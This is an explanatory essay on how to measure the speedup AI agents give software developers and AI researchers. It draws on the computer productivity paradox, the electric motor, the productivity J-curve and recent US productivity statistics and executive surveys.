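# Measuring how much AI speeds up software and research work when output figures stay flat

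## What is being measured, and where the numbers disagree

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a codebase, with little human input. Software developers and AI researchers now hand them much of their coding, but estimates of how much this speeds up the work differ widely. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that developers who take up AI coding tools, agents included, make 180% more commits (saved changes to a codebase) but publish only 30% more releases. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic is improving its Claude models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of the large gain in coding seems to be lost before release in ordinary software, whereas at Anthropic a gain seems to have reached the product itself.

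These figures belong to two chains. The production chain runs from a single task to the worker who does it, to the firm, and to the economy. Part of a gain can be lost at each step. Coding takes up only part of a developer's week, and colleagues have to review and test what the developer writes. A new app that takes its users from an older one adds to its maker's sales but hardly anything to the economy's output. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that still shows at a later stage. In the figures above, pass-through from commits to releases is 30/180, or one sixth.

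Faster researchers can improve AI capability by finding better algorithms. They try more ideas, and some of those ideas let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Training computation multiplied by these efficiency gains is called effective compute. Researchers then use the improved model in their work. AI R&D automation means AI systems taking over parts of the work of developing AI systems. *Technical primer*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the feedback loop this could create, in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Improving a payroll program, by contrast, doesn't speed up its developers' work in this way.

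### Output without a unit

Productivity is output per unit of input. For a steel mill, that might be tonnes per hour worked, since a tonne of steel is much the same from year to year. Software has no comparable unit. Lines of code are easy to count, but the shorter of two programs that do the same job is often better. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may also make code longer. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added more lines per completed change when they could use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates the increase at a factor of between 1.22 and 2.57. Releases are closer to what users receive, but they range from correcting a typo to replacing half the product.

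In most of the economy, statisticians can use prices to add up unlike goods, such as cars and haircuts, because buyers pay for both. Much software has no price because firms use it themselves or give it away. Research is even harder to measure, because a result has to be new to count, so no two results are the same good, and it may take years to learn what one was worth. People measuring AI's effect on such work therefore tend to compare a person, a staff or a whole laboratory with AI to the same one without it. They use four ratios of this kind, which are easy to confuse.

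### Four ratios from one example

A hypothetical developer at an AI laboratory takes a 40-hour week to build the software for one experiment. She spends 20 hours coding and 20 hours on planning, review and meetings. An agent then makes the coding three times faster and changes nothing else.

**Task speedup** is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Her coding drops from 20 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, a task speedup of 3.

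The ratio depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose the agent also builds her an interactive dashboard for the data, an example that METR (2026) uses in a survey of technical workers. The dashboard takes an hour with the agent. It would have taken 15 hours by hand, so she would never have built it. If the dashboard is counted, 35 hours of coding now take 7 hours 40 minutes, which is a speedup of 4.6, but the experiment is scarcely better. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". They are one reason to be cautious about large time savings. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that coding agents made assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster for seven of its technical staff, but treated those factors as a soft upper bound on their real gains.

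**Value uplift** is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it. The set of software for one experiment now takes the developer 26 hours 40 minutes, so she can finish one and a half sets a week. If the extra half set is worth half as much as the full set, her value uplift is 1.5.

Multiplying the share of time a task takes by the extra speed gives the correct gain if the share is measured after the agent arrived. She codes three times as fast, so the extra speed is 2 (three less the original one). Coding now takes a quarter of her time, so her output rises by half. Using the earlier share, one half, would wrongly predict that her output doubles. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this as a standard problem in economics, in which a task that takes less time is like a good whose price has fallen, and the gain depends on how people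 change their spending in response.

The 1.5 also rests on an assumption that each experiment needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice she might code five variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The elasticity of substitution is a number saying how easily one input can replace another; well below 1 means that the scarcer input limits output, and fixed proportions correspond to 0. Kwa gives a formula for the uplift *U* to a researcher's whole output, where *g* is the coding speedup, *β* the share of time that coding took before AI, and *σ* the elasticity:

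U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

For the invented developer, *U* is 1.5 at an elasticity of 0, 1.73 at an elasticity of 1, and 2 at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to *g* to the power *β*.

Real workers report a similar gap between speed and value. The 349 people in METR's survey reported a median speed gain of 3x, but a median value gain of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR worded the question. These answers are somewhat suspect, because participants in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. The difference between the two medians is probably more informative than either median alone.

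The gain in output depends as much on the share of work AI assists as on the speedup. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) discusses an estimate that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a speedup of 5. The calculation gives assisted tasks a weight of 0.11, so the implied gain in output is only around 17% (0.11 × ln 5). METR suspects that even 17% is too high because of a selection effect, in which the tasks people gave to Claude differ systematically from those left out.

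In the invented laboratory, each experiment also takes 40 hours from colleagues who choose what to test and interpret the results, and the agent doesn't help them. An experiment used to take 80 staff hours and now takes 66 hours 40 minutes. The same staff can therefore run 1.2 times as many experiments, provided the laboratory moves people to wherever work piles up. This 1.2 is the **labour multiplier**, which is how many times faster the whole staff would have to work, in everything it does, to achieve the same without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes meetings, thinking and writing along with coding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a multiplier of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve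 less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

The **progress multiplier** is the pace at which AI capabilities improve, divided by the pace before AI contributed much to the research. It is smaller than the labour multiplier for two reasons. First, experiments need computers as well as people. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter about equally, so the search for better algorithms speeds up by the square root of the labour multiplier, which here is √1.2, or about 1.10. Second, models also improve because companies train them with more computation. If that growth continues as before and accounts for half of all progress, the developer's threefold speedup in coding makes the laboratory's models improve 1.05 times as fast, or 5% faster.

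Working backwards through the same steps, Cotra calculates that AI would need to produce a labour multiplier of roughly 4 to 9 to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Faster coding alone could not achieve this in the invented laboratory. Even if the agent wrote all the code instantly, an experiment would still take 60 hours, which would limit the labour multiplier to 1.33 and the progress multiplier to about 1.08.

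Fixed proportions are probably too strict an assumption for Anthropic, though. Kwa points out that under them, with half of all time spent on coding, code output could at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. With an elasticity of 1, that rise implies an uplift of 2.8, if the line count is taken at face value. This is still short of 4, although it describes the second quarter of 2026, some months before the end of METR's assessment. The rest would have to come from later gains in coding, from help with other parts of research, or from causes other than AI. The pace may also have less than doubled. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

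### Unmeasured gains and lost gains

When people report large speedups but output figures stay flat, the gain may be real but missing from the figures, or it may be lost before it becomes output. In the invented laboratory, either could explain an unchanged count of one experiment a week. If the developer spends the 13 hours 20 minutes she saves on checking data and repeating doubtful runs, the results become more reliable, but the count doesn't measure this gain. If she instead writes software for additional experiments and her colleagues are too busy to use it, the gain is lost because the software waits in a queue and the laboratory's work is worth no more than before.

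Better measurement would reveal the extra reliability but would not shorten the queue, which shrinks only if the laboratory hires more people to run experiments or finds an agent that can do their work. Economists have argued over a similar question since 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases may have several causes at once, even within one firm. Some of the extra commits may make releases fuller or more reliable, which a count of releases doesn't capture. Others may be waiting for review, and others may be code that nobody much needed. Kwa reports that METR's own staff produce plenty of this unneeded code, for example by redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

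Forecasters of AI R&D automation need to know how much of the gain is unmeasured and how much is lost. If most of it is unmeasured, flat figures are weak evidence against fast automation, because faster researchers bring the next model closer even if nobody measures the speedup. If most of it is lost, it matters where it is lost. Software firms may lose gains because customers have no use for more apps, but this is a poor guide to AI companies, which use their own research code. Gains lost in review, or in deciding what to build, are a better guide because AI companies have to do that work too.

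Losses of this kind can also end abruptly. The invented laboratory has a labour multiplier of 1.2 when coding is three times faster, and further improvement in coding adds little. If agents then made the colleagues' 40 hours three times faster as well, an experiment would take 40 hours of labour in all and the multiplier would rise from 1.2 to 2. No one could have predicted a jump of that size from the earlier small gains.

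## The computer productivity paradox and how it was resolved

American firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s onwards, but for about two decades the national statistics showed no benefit. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reports that the computing power delivered to the US economy grew more than a hundredfold in that time, while productivity growth slowed. Robert Solow's one-sentence remark in a 1987 book review made this one of the best-known puzzles in economics.

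Output per hour in US private business outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996, according to official data discussed in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in measured labour and capital do not explain, so it should capture gains from better methods. TFP grew by 0.35% a year in 1972–88 and 0.11% in 1988–96. The later rate was almost two percentage points below that of the 1950s and 1960s.

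Growth then revived. Oliner and Sichel (2000) calculated in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that output per hour rose by 2.66% a year in 1996–99, up from 1.61% in 1991–95. Their rates aren't exactly comparable with David's because they used accounts that statisticians had revised in 1999.

### Explanations offered before the revival

Brynjolfsson's simplest answer was that the country's stock of information technology (IT) was too small for national figures to show whether it was an excellent investment or a terrible one. In the early 1990s the stock was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned a return of 20%, it raised output by 2%. Firms had taken about 30 years to build it up, so its contribution to growth averaged less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Any return between −20% and +40% would have changed growth by no more than about 0.1 points a year.

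That doesn't explain why economists also struggled to find gains in individual firms and industries. Brynjolfsson sorted the possible reasons into four groups: mismeasured output, delays before the gains appeared, gains that some firms made at the expense of others, and mismanagement.

Mismeasurement was the explanation he thought most important. Managers said that computers improved quality, variety, speed and customer service, all of which official output figures measure poorly. A clothing maker that adds colours and sizes usually looks less productive than one that makes a single shirt. Cash machines can even lower a bank's measured productivity, because customers write fewer cheques. Martin Baily and Robert Gordon corrected some official measurement practices for finance, insurance and real estate, which added 2.3 percentage points a year to the sector's measured productivity growth between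 1973 and 1987.

David accepted that such errors exist but calculated that they explain little of the slowdown. A constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period, so only a growing error can produce a slowdown. The error might have grown because sectors with hard-to-measure output expanded from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to about 60% in 1969–90, but this shift accounts for a fall of only 0.13 percentage points in the growth of output per hour, less than 12% of the slowdown. David thought faster product turnover was a more promising explanation, since statisticians tend to add new goods to price indexes late, after their steepest price falls. He roughly estimated that new products may have risen from 9% to 46% of the range in an average supermarket between 1975 and 1992, but he didn't estimate the size of the resulting error.

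The optimistic explanation was that the benefits of IT lagged behind the investment. Many executives in one survey expected IT to take as long as five years to pay off, and an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that IT most strongly affected how firms were organised after two to three years. Delays of this length can explain a few years of weak productivity, but hardly two decades of it.

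Some of the gains may have come at competitors' expense. A firm that uses computers for market research may win customers from a rival without adding to total output. Gordon (2000), in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions*, gives the later example of the bookseller Borders, which invested in the internet to defend its market share against Amazon. If taking business from rivals were the main explanation, though, heavy users of IT should have done visibly better than other firms. Gary Loveman's study of 60 manufacturing business units, one of the early studies Brynjolfsson reviewed, found that IT contributed roughly nothing to their output over five years.

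Loveman's result fits better with mismanagement, in which firms bought the wrong systems or used them badly. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar of IT in US manufacturing returned only about 80 cents of value. A study of medical supply wholesalers found that heavy investors in IT tended to perform either very well or very badly, perhaps because computers help well-organised firms and confuse the rest. Brynjolfsson also warned that faster information processing creates a bottleneck at each person in the chain, which more IT spending won't remove. But the data were poor. Donald Siegel and Zvi Griliches found that industries that invested more in computers had faster productivity growth in the 1980s, but they also found that the government had defined some industries inconsistently over time.

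### The electric motor

In 1990 Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained why the lag might be much longer than five years. He compared the computer with the electric motor, which manufacturers had used for decades before their productivity surged.

A nineteenth-century factory usually took its power from a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

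Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine and kept everything else. In 1895 a professor visiting a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, found the new motors in the basement beside the old engines, with one motor driving 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its floors were laid out as before. Some factories later moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Only "unit drive", with a motor for each machine, made the shafts unnecessary. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and firms gained most when they designed new factories around this layout.

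All this took about 40 years. Motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in US manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed 50% only around 1920, and reached 78% in 1929. In Devine's data, manufacturing output per hour rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929, and output per unit of capital rose by 52% after falling for 40 years.

David pointed out that a late surge in productivity growth follows partly from algebra. Suppose that rebuilding a factory cuts its costs by a fraction *d*, and that rebuilt factories' share of production, *s*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Average cost, relative to 1 for an old factory, is then 1 − *d*·*s*. It falls by the largest amount per year when *s* is one half, but because it keeps falling after that, the largest percentage fall comes somewhat later. If rebuilding halves a factory's costs, productivity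 growth peaks when *s* is about 59%.

Computers in 1990 were far from that point. They provided 0.56% of the services of all business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. David compared this level to that of electrification in manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century. Like the early mills with their motors, many firms had also added personal computers to existing mainframes without reorganising the work, often using them only as terminals.

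The contribution of motors to the surge of the 1920s is less certain than the story suggests. David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with TFP growth in manufacturing, but labour markets and management methods also changed in that decade. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), the effect has been hard to quantify because few data on individual factories survived the destruction of census records.

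### The revival of the late 1990s

Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour into contributions from more capital per hour, better-qualified workers and TFP. Each type of capital contributes its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Computer hardware earned 1.4% of business income in 1991–95 and its stock grew by 17.5% a year, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to yearly output growth. In 1996–99 its share was 1.8% and its growth 36%, and the contribution rose to about 0.6 points. The same method applied to output per hour gives these figures, in percentage points a year:

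| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| from IT capital | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| from other capital | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| from labour quality | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| from TFP | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

Productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of this increase to IT, with 0.46 points coming from its use and 0.26 from more efficient production of computers and their chips.

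Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found a similar acceleration with a broader measure of output. By their estimate, output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in 1995–98, about one point faster than in 1990–95. Additional capital contributed 0.49 points of the rise and TFP 0.63, while slower improvement in labour quality subtracted 0.12. TFP growth rose from 0.34% a year in 1973–95 to 0.99% in 1995–98. They traced much of this gain to the industries that make IT and found little evidence that it had spread to the industries that use IT. Finance and other services were among the heaviest users, but their measured productivity still grew slowly.

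These contributions are partly assumed, because Oliner and Sichel did not observe what computers earned. They assumed that firms make the same net return on every kind of capital, which implies that a personal computer had to earn 68% of its value in 1997, with 4% as a net return and the rest covering wear and falling prices. If firms had wasted the money, the method would still have shown a contribution from computers, and the waste would have appeared as lower TFP growth. Since TFP growth more than doubled, large-scale waste seems unlikely.

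Gordon attributed much of the revival to the business cycle and found no acceleration in trend TFP in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing. Oliner and Sichel replied that new data had weakened his case. Gordon had first estimated that trend productivity growth rose by 0.3 percentage points, all of it from computer makers. With the revised accounts, he put the rise at about 0.5 points, leaving 0.2 points for sources other than computer makers. Oliner and Sichel's own estimate of TFP growth outside the computer and chip industries doubled, from 0.31% to 0.63% a year, but they didn't try to separate trend from cycle, so the doubling doesn't refute Gordon.

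Later evidence weakened the claim that the gain was narrow. Industry data showed that productivity growth rose in most industries after 1995, and rose most in those that made IT or used it most intensively. Trucking firms, for example, used on-board computers to get more work out of each vehicle. The gains also continued through the 2001 recession. Output per hour rose by 2% that year, which is unusually strong for a downturn.

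Gordon was closer to the truth about how long the boom would last. Some years later, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh found that IT had become less important since the dot-com crash of 2000, but they still projected private productivity growth of about 2.4% a year for the next decade. Actual growth was well below 2%. By 2016 Gordon was arguing that smartphones and social media cannot compare in economic value with electricity, indoor sanitation and modern transport, a view discussed in *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth* (2023).

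Computers appeared in the productivity statistics once firms had bought enough of them and chip makers had become much more efficient. The slowdown in productivity growth in the 1970s is a separate puzzle. Growth accounting attributes it to a fall in TFP but doesn't explain that fall.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend money on reorganisation before they see the benefits, and most of that spending is never recorded as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson had noticed part of this problem in 1993. Firms deducted the cost of software and training in the year they bought them, although the benefits lasted for years. While this spending kept rising, the new costs hid the benefits of earlier spending. He later developed the idea with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls and then rises above its starting level.

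The curve follows from a small amount of accounting. Suppose that a firm's workforce and machines stay the same. Part of their effort produces goods for sale, worth *Y* a year. The rest goes into reorganisation, worth *N* a year, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. Statisticians record *Y* but miss *N*. The reorganisation builds up a stock of know-how, *U*, and each dollar of know-how raises total output by *r* dollars a year. If the firm produced *Q* before it began, then

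Y = Q + r·U − N

and from one year to the next

ΔY = r·ΔU − ΔN

Because measured labour and capital are constant, measured TFP growth is the percentage change in *Y*. At the start, *N* is rising and there is hardly any know-how yet, so measured TFP falls. Later, *N* levels off or shrinks while the know-how adds to output, so measured TFP rises. True TFP never changes, because the know-how is capital that the firm has paid for.

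In the following invented example, the firm starts with output of $100 million and takes four years to reorganise. Its know-how returns 25% a year (*r* = 0.25) and does not wear out. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Reorganisation (N) | Know-how at start of year (U) | Recorded output (Y) | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 91.25 | −3.9% |
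| 3 | 10 | 15 | 93.75 | +2.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 101.25 | +8.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 107.5 | +6.2% |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 107.5 | 0.0% |

An economist who looked at the firm in year 2 would find that the new technology had reduced its output by almost 9%. One who looked only at years 3 to 5 would see a boom and might expect it to continue, but growth stops as soon as the reorganisation is complete. The firm doesn't make up its lost output until year 7.

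Michael Kiley built a related cost into growth accounting in 1999. In his model, heavy investment in computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and he estimated that computers had lowered US output growth by about 0.3 points a year since the mid-1970s. He expected them to add about half a point once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he had exaggerated the transition, since mature computer systems also need constant support and training. The same objection applies to the invented firm. If the firm had to keep spending $3 million a year on upkeep, its output would settle at $104.5 million instead of $107.5 million.

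### Whether the history applies to AI agents

Writers on AI often use this history to explain why large gains might still be coming. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on David's work, suggests that an important innovation may even seem to slow productivity growth at first, while firms invest in learning to use it. The comparison holds only if AI agents resemble computers and motors in several specific ways.

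One explanation is that computers were too small a part of the economy before 1990 to affect national growth much. We can make the same calculation for AI from what firms spend on it and the return they earn. But small scale cannot explain flat figures measured close to the work itself. AI is a substantial part of the work of the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, yet most of the developers' gain in commits did not show up in the count of releases.

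There also has to be an old arrangement that, like the line shaft, keeps the new technology from raising productivity. Code review is a plausible candidate in software. But a software firm can change its review rules in weeks, whereas a manufacturer had to put up a new building, so there is no reason to expect a delay of 40 years. Retraining people and deciding who answers for an agent's mistakes would take longer, though probably not decades. David warned against predicting the path of computers from that of motors, and thought that close numerical matches between the two were probably coincidences.

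Rapid improvement in agents could shorten or lengthen the delay. Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison of computing with electricity because computing became cheaper much faster. David answered that the pace of the transition depended less on price than on how easily firms could change everything around the new machines. He also observed that constant innovation in software disrupted the routines that make people efficient. If each new generation of agents makes existing procedures obsolete, a firm may have to keep reorganising and remain near the bottom of the J-curve.

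The chip industry's record is more directly relevant to AI companies. Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP in semiconductor production grew by about 31% a year from 1974 to 1990, during the paradox. The industry was so small that this added only 0.08 percentage points a year to growth in the whole business sector. Figures for the whole economy could therefore stay flat while the industry that made the new technology progressed extremely fast, and the same could happen with AI research.

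Lags can be used to explain away any flat output figure, because the gain can always be expected later. Such an explanation can be tested only if it specifies when the gain should appear. Brynjolfsson gave a rough time in 1993, when he wrote that if computers were productive, their effect on national output should become noticeable in the near future. It did within about three years. David made a weaker claim, using the history of the electric motor to argue that disappointment in 1990 was premature, but not that a surge had to follow.

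A firm's claim that the J-curve explains its flat output can be tested sooner than that, because if the claim is right, staff must be spending the missing time on reorganisation. In year 2 of the example, recorded output is $8.75 million below its starting level because staff are doing $10 million worth of reorganisation. A software company in the same position should have timesheets that show many hours spent on retraining, writing new procedures and rebuilding test systems. It should also be able to say when those hours will stop rising, since recorded output in the example begins to recover in the year that reorganisation work stops rising. If its developers are using agents but otherwise working as before, there is no hidden investment that will raise output later, and the time they save on coding is being lost in some other way.

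## What national statistics and company surveys show about AI

American output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at about its average rate since 1947. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both figures cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of gross domestic product (GDP).

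The bureau's latest TFP figures cover 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these growth rates, in per cent a year:

| | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Both measures slowed in 2025, although more people were using AI at work. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries that year, with the largest gain in wholesale trade, according to a bureau report carried by Targeted News Service.

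Output per hour then grew at annualised rates of 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6% in the first three quarters of 2026. These figures are provisional. In September the bureau still put second-quarter growth at 1.4%. Quartz (2026) reported that it had also lowered its first-quarter figure after a cut in estimated GDP growth from 2.0% to 1.6%. Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour combines data on prices, hours worked, and spending and incomes, all of which are prone to error and revision.

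Quarterly growth is also erratic, so one quarter at 3.6% is weak evidence of a lasting change. For all businesses, including farms, the annualised rate was −1.0% in the first quarter of 2025 and 5.2% in the third.

### Take-off or temporary boost

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible. According to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), he based this on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing with hardly any extra workers, so he estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade. He concluded that firms were leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and starting to see the benefits, but he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. The Decoder notes that he co-founded an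 AI consulting firm.

His estimate was too high. When he made it, forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annualised 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The first official figure was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The bureau first reported productivity growth of 2.2% for the full year 2025 (summarised by CME Group), then revised it to 2.1% (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026).

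The revised data still changed some minds. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that national figures were showing signs of gains from AI and that Jason Furman of Harvard now agreed with Brynjolfsson. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu of MIT remains much more sceptical and that his models give far lower estimates. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes an older dispute, in which Brynjolfsson expected productivity to grow by at least 1.8% a year through the 2020s and Robert Gordon doubted it. Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, so Brynjolfsson is ahead, but that period includes the pandemic and several years in which few people used AI at work.

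Sceptics point to investment and the labour market. Furman himself had estimated that data centres and related spending produced about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and extra equipment can raise output per hour without better methods. Tighter immigration policy can also raise average output per hour by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Weak hiring, however, may be slowing productivity growth. An economist at Wells Fargo suggests in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that productivity could be growing even faster if more people were moving to jobs that suited them better.

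The bureau's accounts give these explanations modest support. Increases in capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, more than TFP did but less than capital's 1.1 points in 2024. Changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce contributed 0.4 points, up from 0.3, although that measure misses shifts of workers between industries. Growth in output per hour fell in 2025, which is a larger problem for the view that a take-off happened that year.

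National statistics don't rule out that the economy is in the early stage of a lasting period of high productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that such a period has begun. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57% using output per hour and 21% using total factor productivity (TFP). The economists also ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was under way. The probabilities were rising then but still inconclusive, and the estimate was again higher using output per hour.

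The clearest sign of AI is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's output per worker usually grows fast, but 13.7% is above even its average of 7.7% since 2010.

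The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. Six points of extra growth there would add about 0.4 points to national growth. It is unclear how much of the extra growth comes from people working faster with AI. A data centre that installs more servers and rents them out also raises its output per worker, even if its staff never use AI.

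### What executives report

*U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) describes a survey in which Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to The Economist, nine out of ten saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity, and the executives themselves used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week.

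That result is compatible with a gain that matters nationally. If one in ten equally sized firms had become 5% more productive and the rest had not changed, nine in ten executives would correctly report no improvement, but average productivity would be 0.5% higher. Brynjolfsson describes a similar pattern, in which a small group of "power users" automate whole processes with agents while many businesses barely use AI. Executives would also find it hard to notice a 0.5% gain spread evenly across all firms, because sales and staffing change by more than that for other reasons.

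Workers' use of AI suggests a gain of about this size. The share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. A review by Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and colleagues found that AI typically raises productivity by 15–30% in real workplaces. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase by these gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points of extra national growth, close to The Economist's estimate of 0.25 to 0.5. The Economist thinks even this is too high, because workers may not use the saved time productively and may have to correct poor AI output. But the estimate could also be too low, because the hours data stop in mid-2025 and the share of workers using generative AI reached 41% that November, up from 31% a year earlier.

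Payroll records show a larger effect on employment than executives report on productivity. Brynjolfsson found that AI was disproportionately affecting workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The effect grew by about half a percentage point a month in data up to April 2026, and it remained when he excluded the technology industry, Fortune reports. But junior jobs can decline without output per hour rising, for example if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

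### How software enters the national accounts

Software work can improve without the gain showing up in national figures. GDP is the total that buyers pay for final goods and services, including investment by firms. Statisticians then divide the value of each product by a price index so that inflation doesn't count as growth.

When a firm buys packaged software, or custom software from a contractor, to use for several years, statisticians count the price it paid as investment. They usually treat a monthly subscription as a running cost, like electricity. If a bank subscribes to an AI service but sells no more than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP goes up and the bank's goes down by the same amount.

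For packaged software, measured real output depends heavily on the price index. If a publisher doubles what its program can do and still charges $100, real output rises only when statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price, and they have to judge how large the improvement is.

In-house software isn't sold, so it has no price, and statisticians value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly the developers' pay. They also have to build its price index largely from costs. They can mix in the prices of packaged software or assume some rate of productivity growth, but neither adjustment measures how fast the firm's own developers work.

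Free products are even harder to measure. If advertising pays for an app, the advertisers' spending counts as a running cost for them, and the benefit to users is not included in GDP. A program that volunteers write and give away adds nothing directly to GDP.

A hypothetical insurer illustrates what can happen when software is valued at cost. It employs 100 developers at $200,000 each and builds ten internal systems in the first year. In the second year, AI agents make the developers twice as productive. The insurer can keep the whole team and build 20 systems, or keep half the team and build ten. Pay per developer stays the same and, for simplicity, the agents are free.

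| | Year 1 | Year 2, same team | Year 2, half the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Wage bill ($ million) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Price index based on pay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recorded real investment ($ million) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Value at year 1 cost per system ($ million) | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If the insurer keeps the same team, its software output doubles but the accounts record no growth. If it halves the team, it gets as much new software as before, but recorded investment falls by half. Recorded output per developer is $200,000 in every case. If the insurer paid $1 million for the agents, recorded investment would rise by $1 million whether the agents doubled the team's output or had no effect on it.

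The gain can still show up in the statistics later. If the additional systems let the insurer sell more policies with the same staff, output per hour in insurance will rise. This increase will look like TFP growth because the accounts don't record the extra software. Recorded software counts as capital, so a larger stock of it raises output per hour but not necessarily TFP. The business capital stock grew by 2.7% in 2024. Packaged software contributed 0.4 percentage points of this, custom software 0.3 and in-house software 0.1, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

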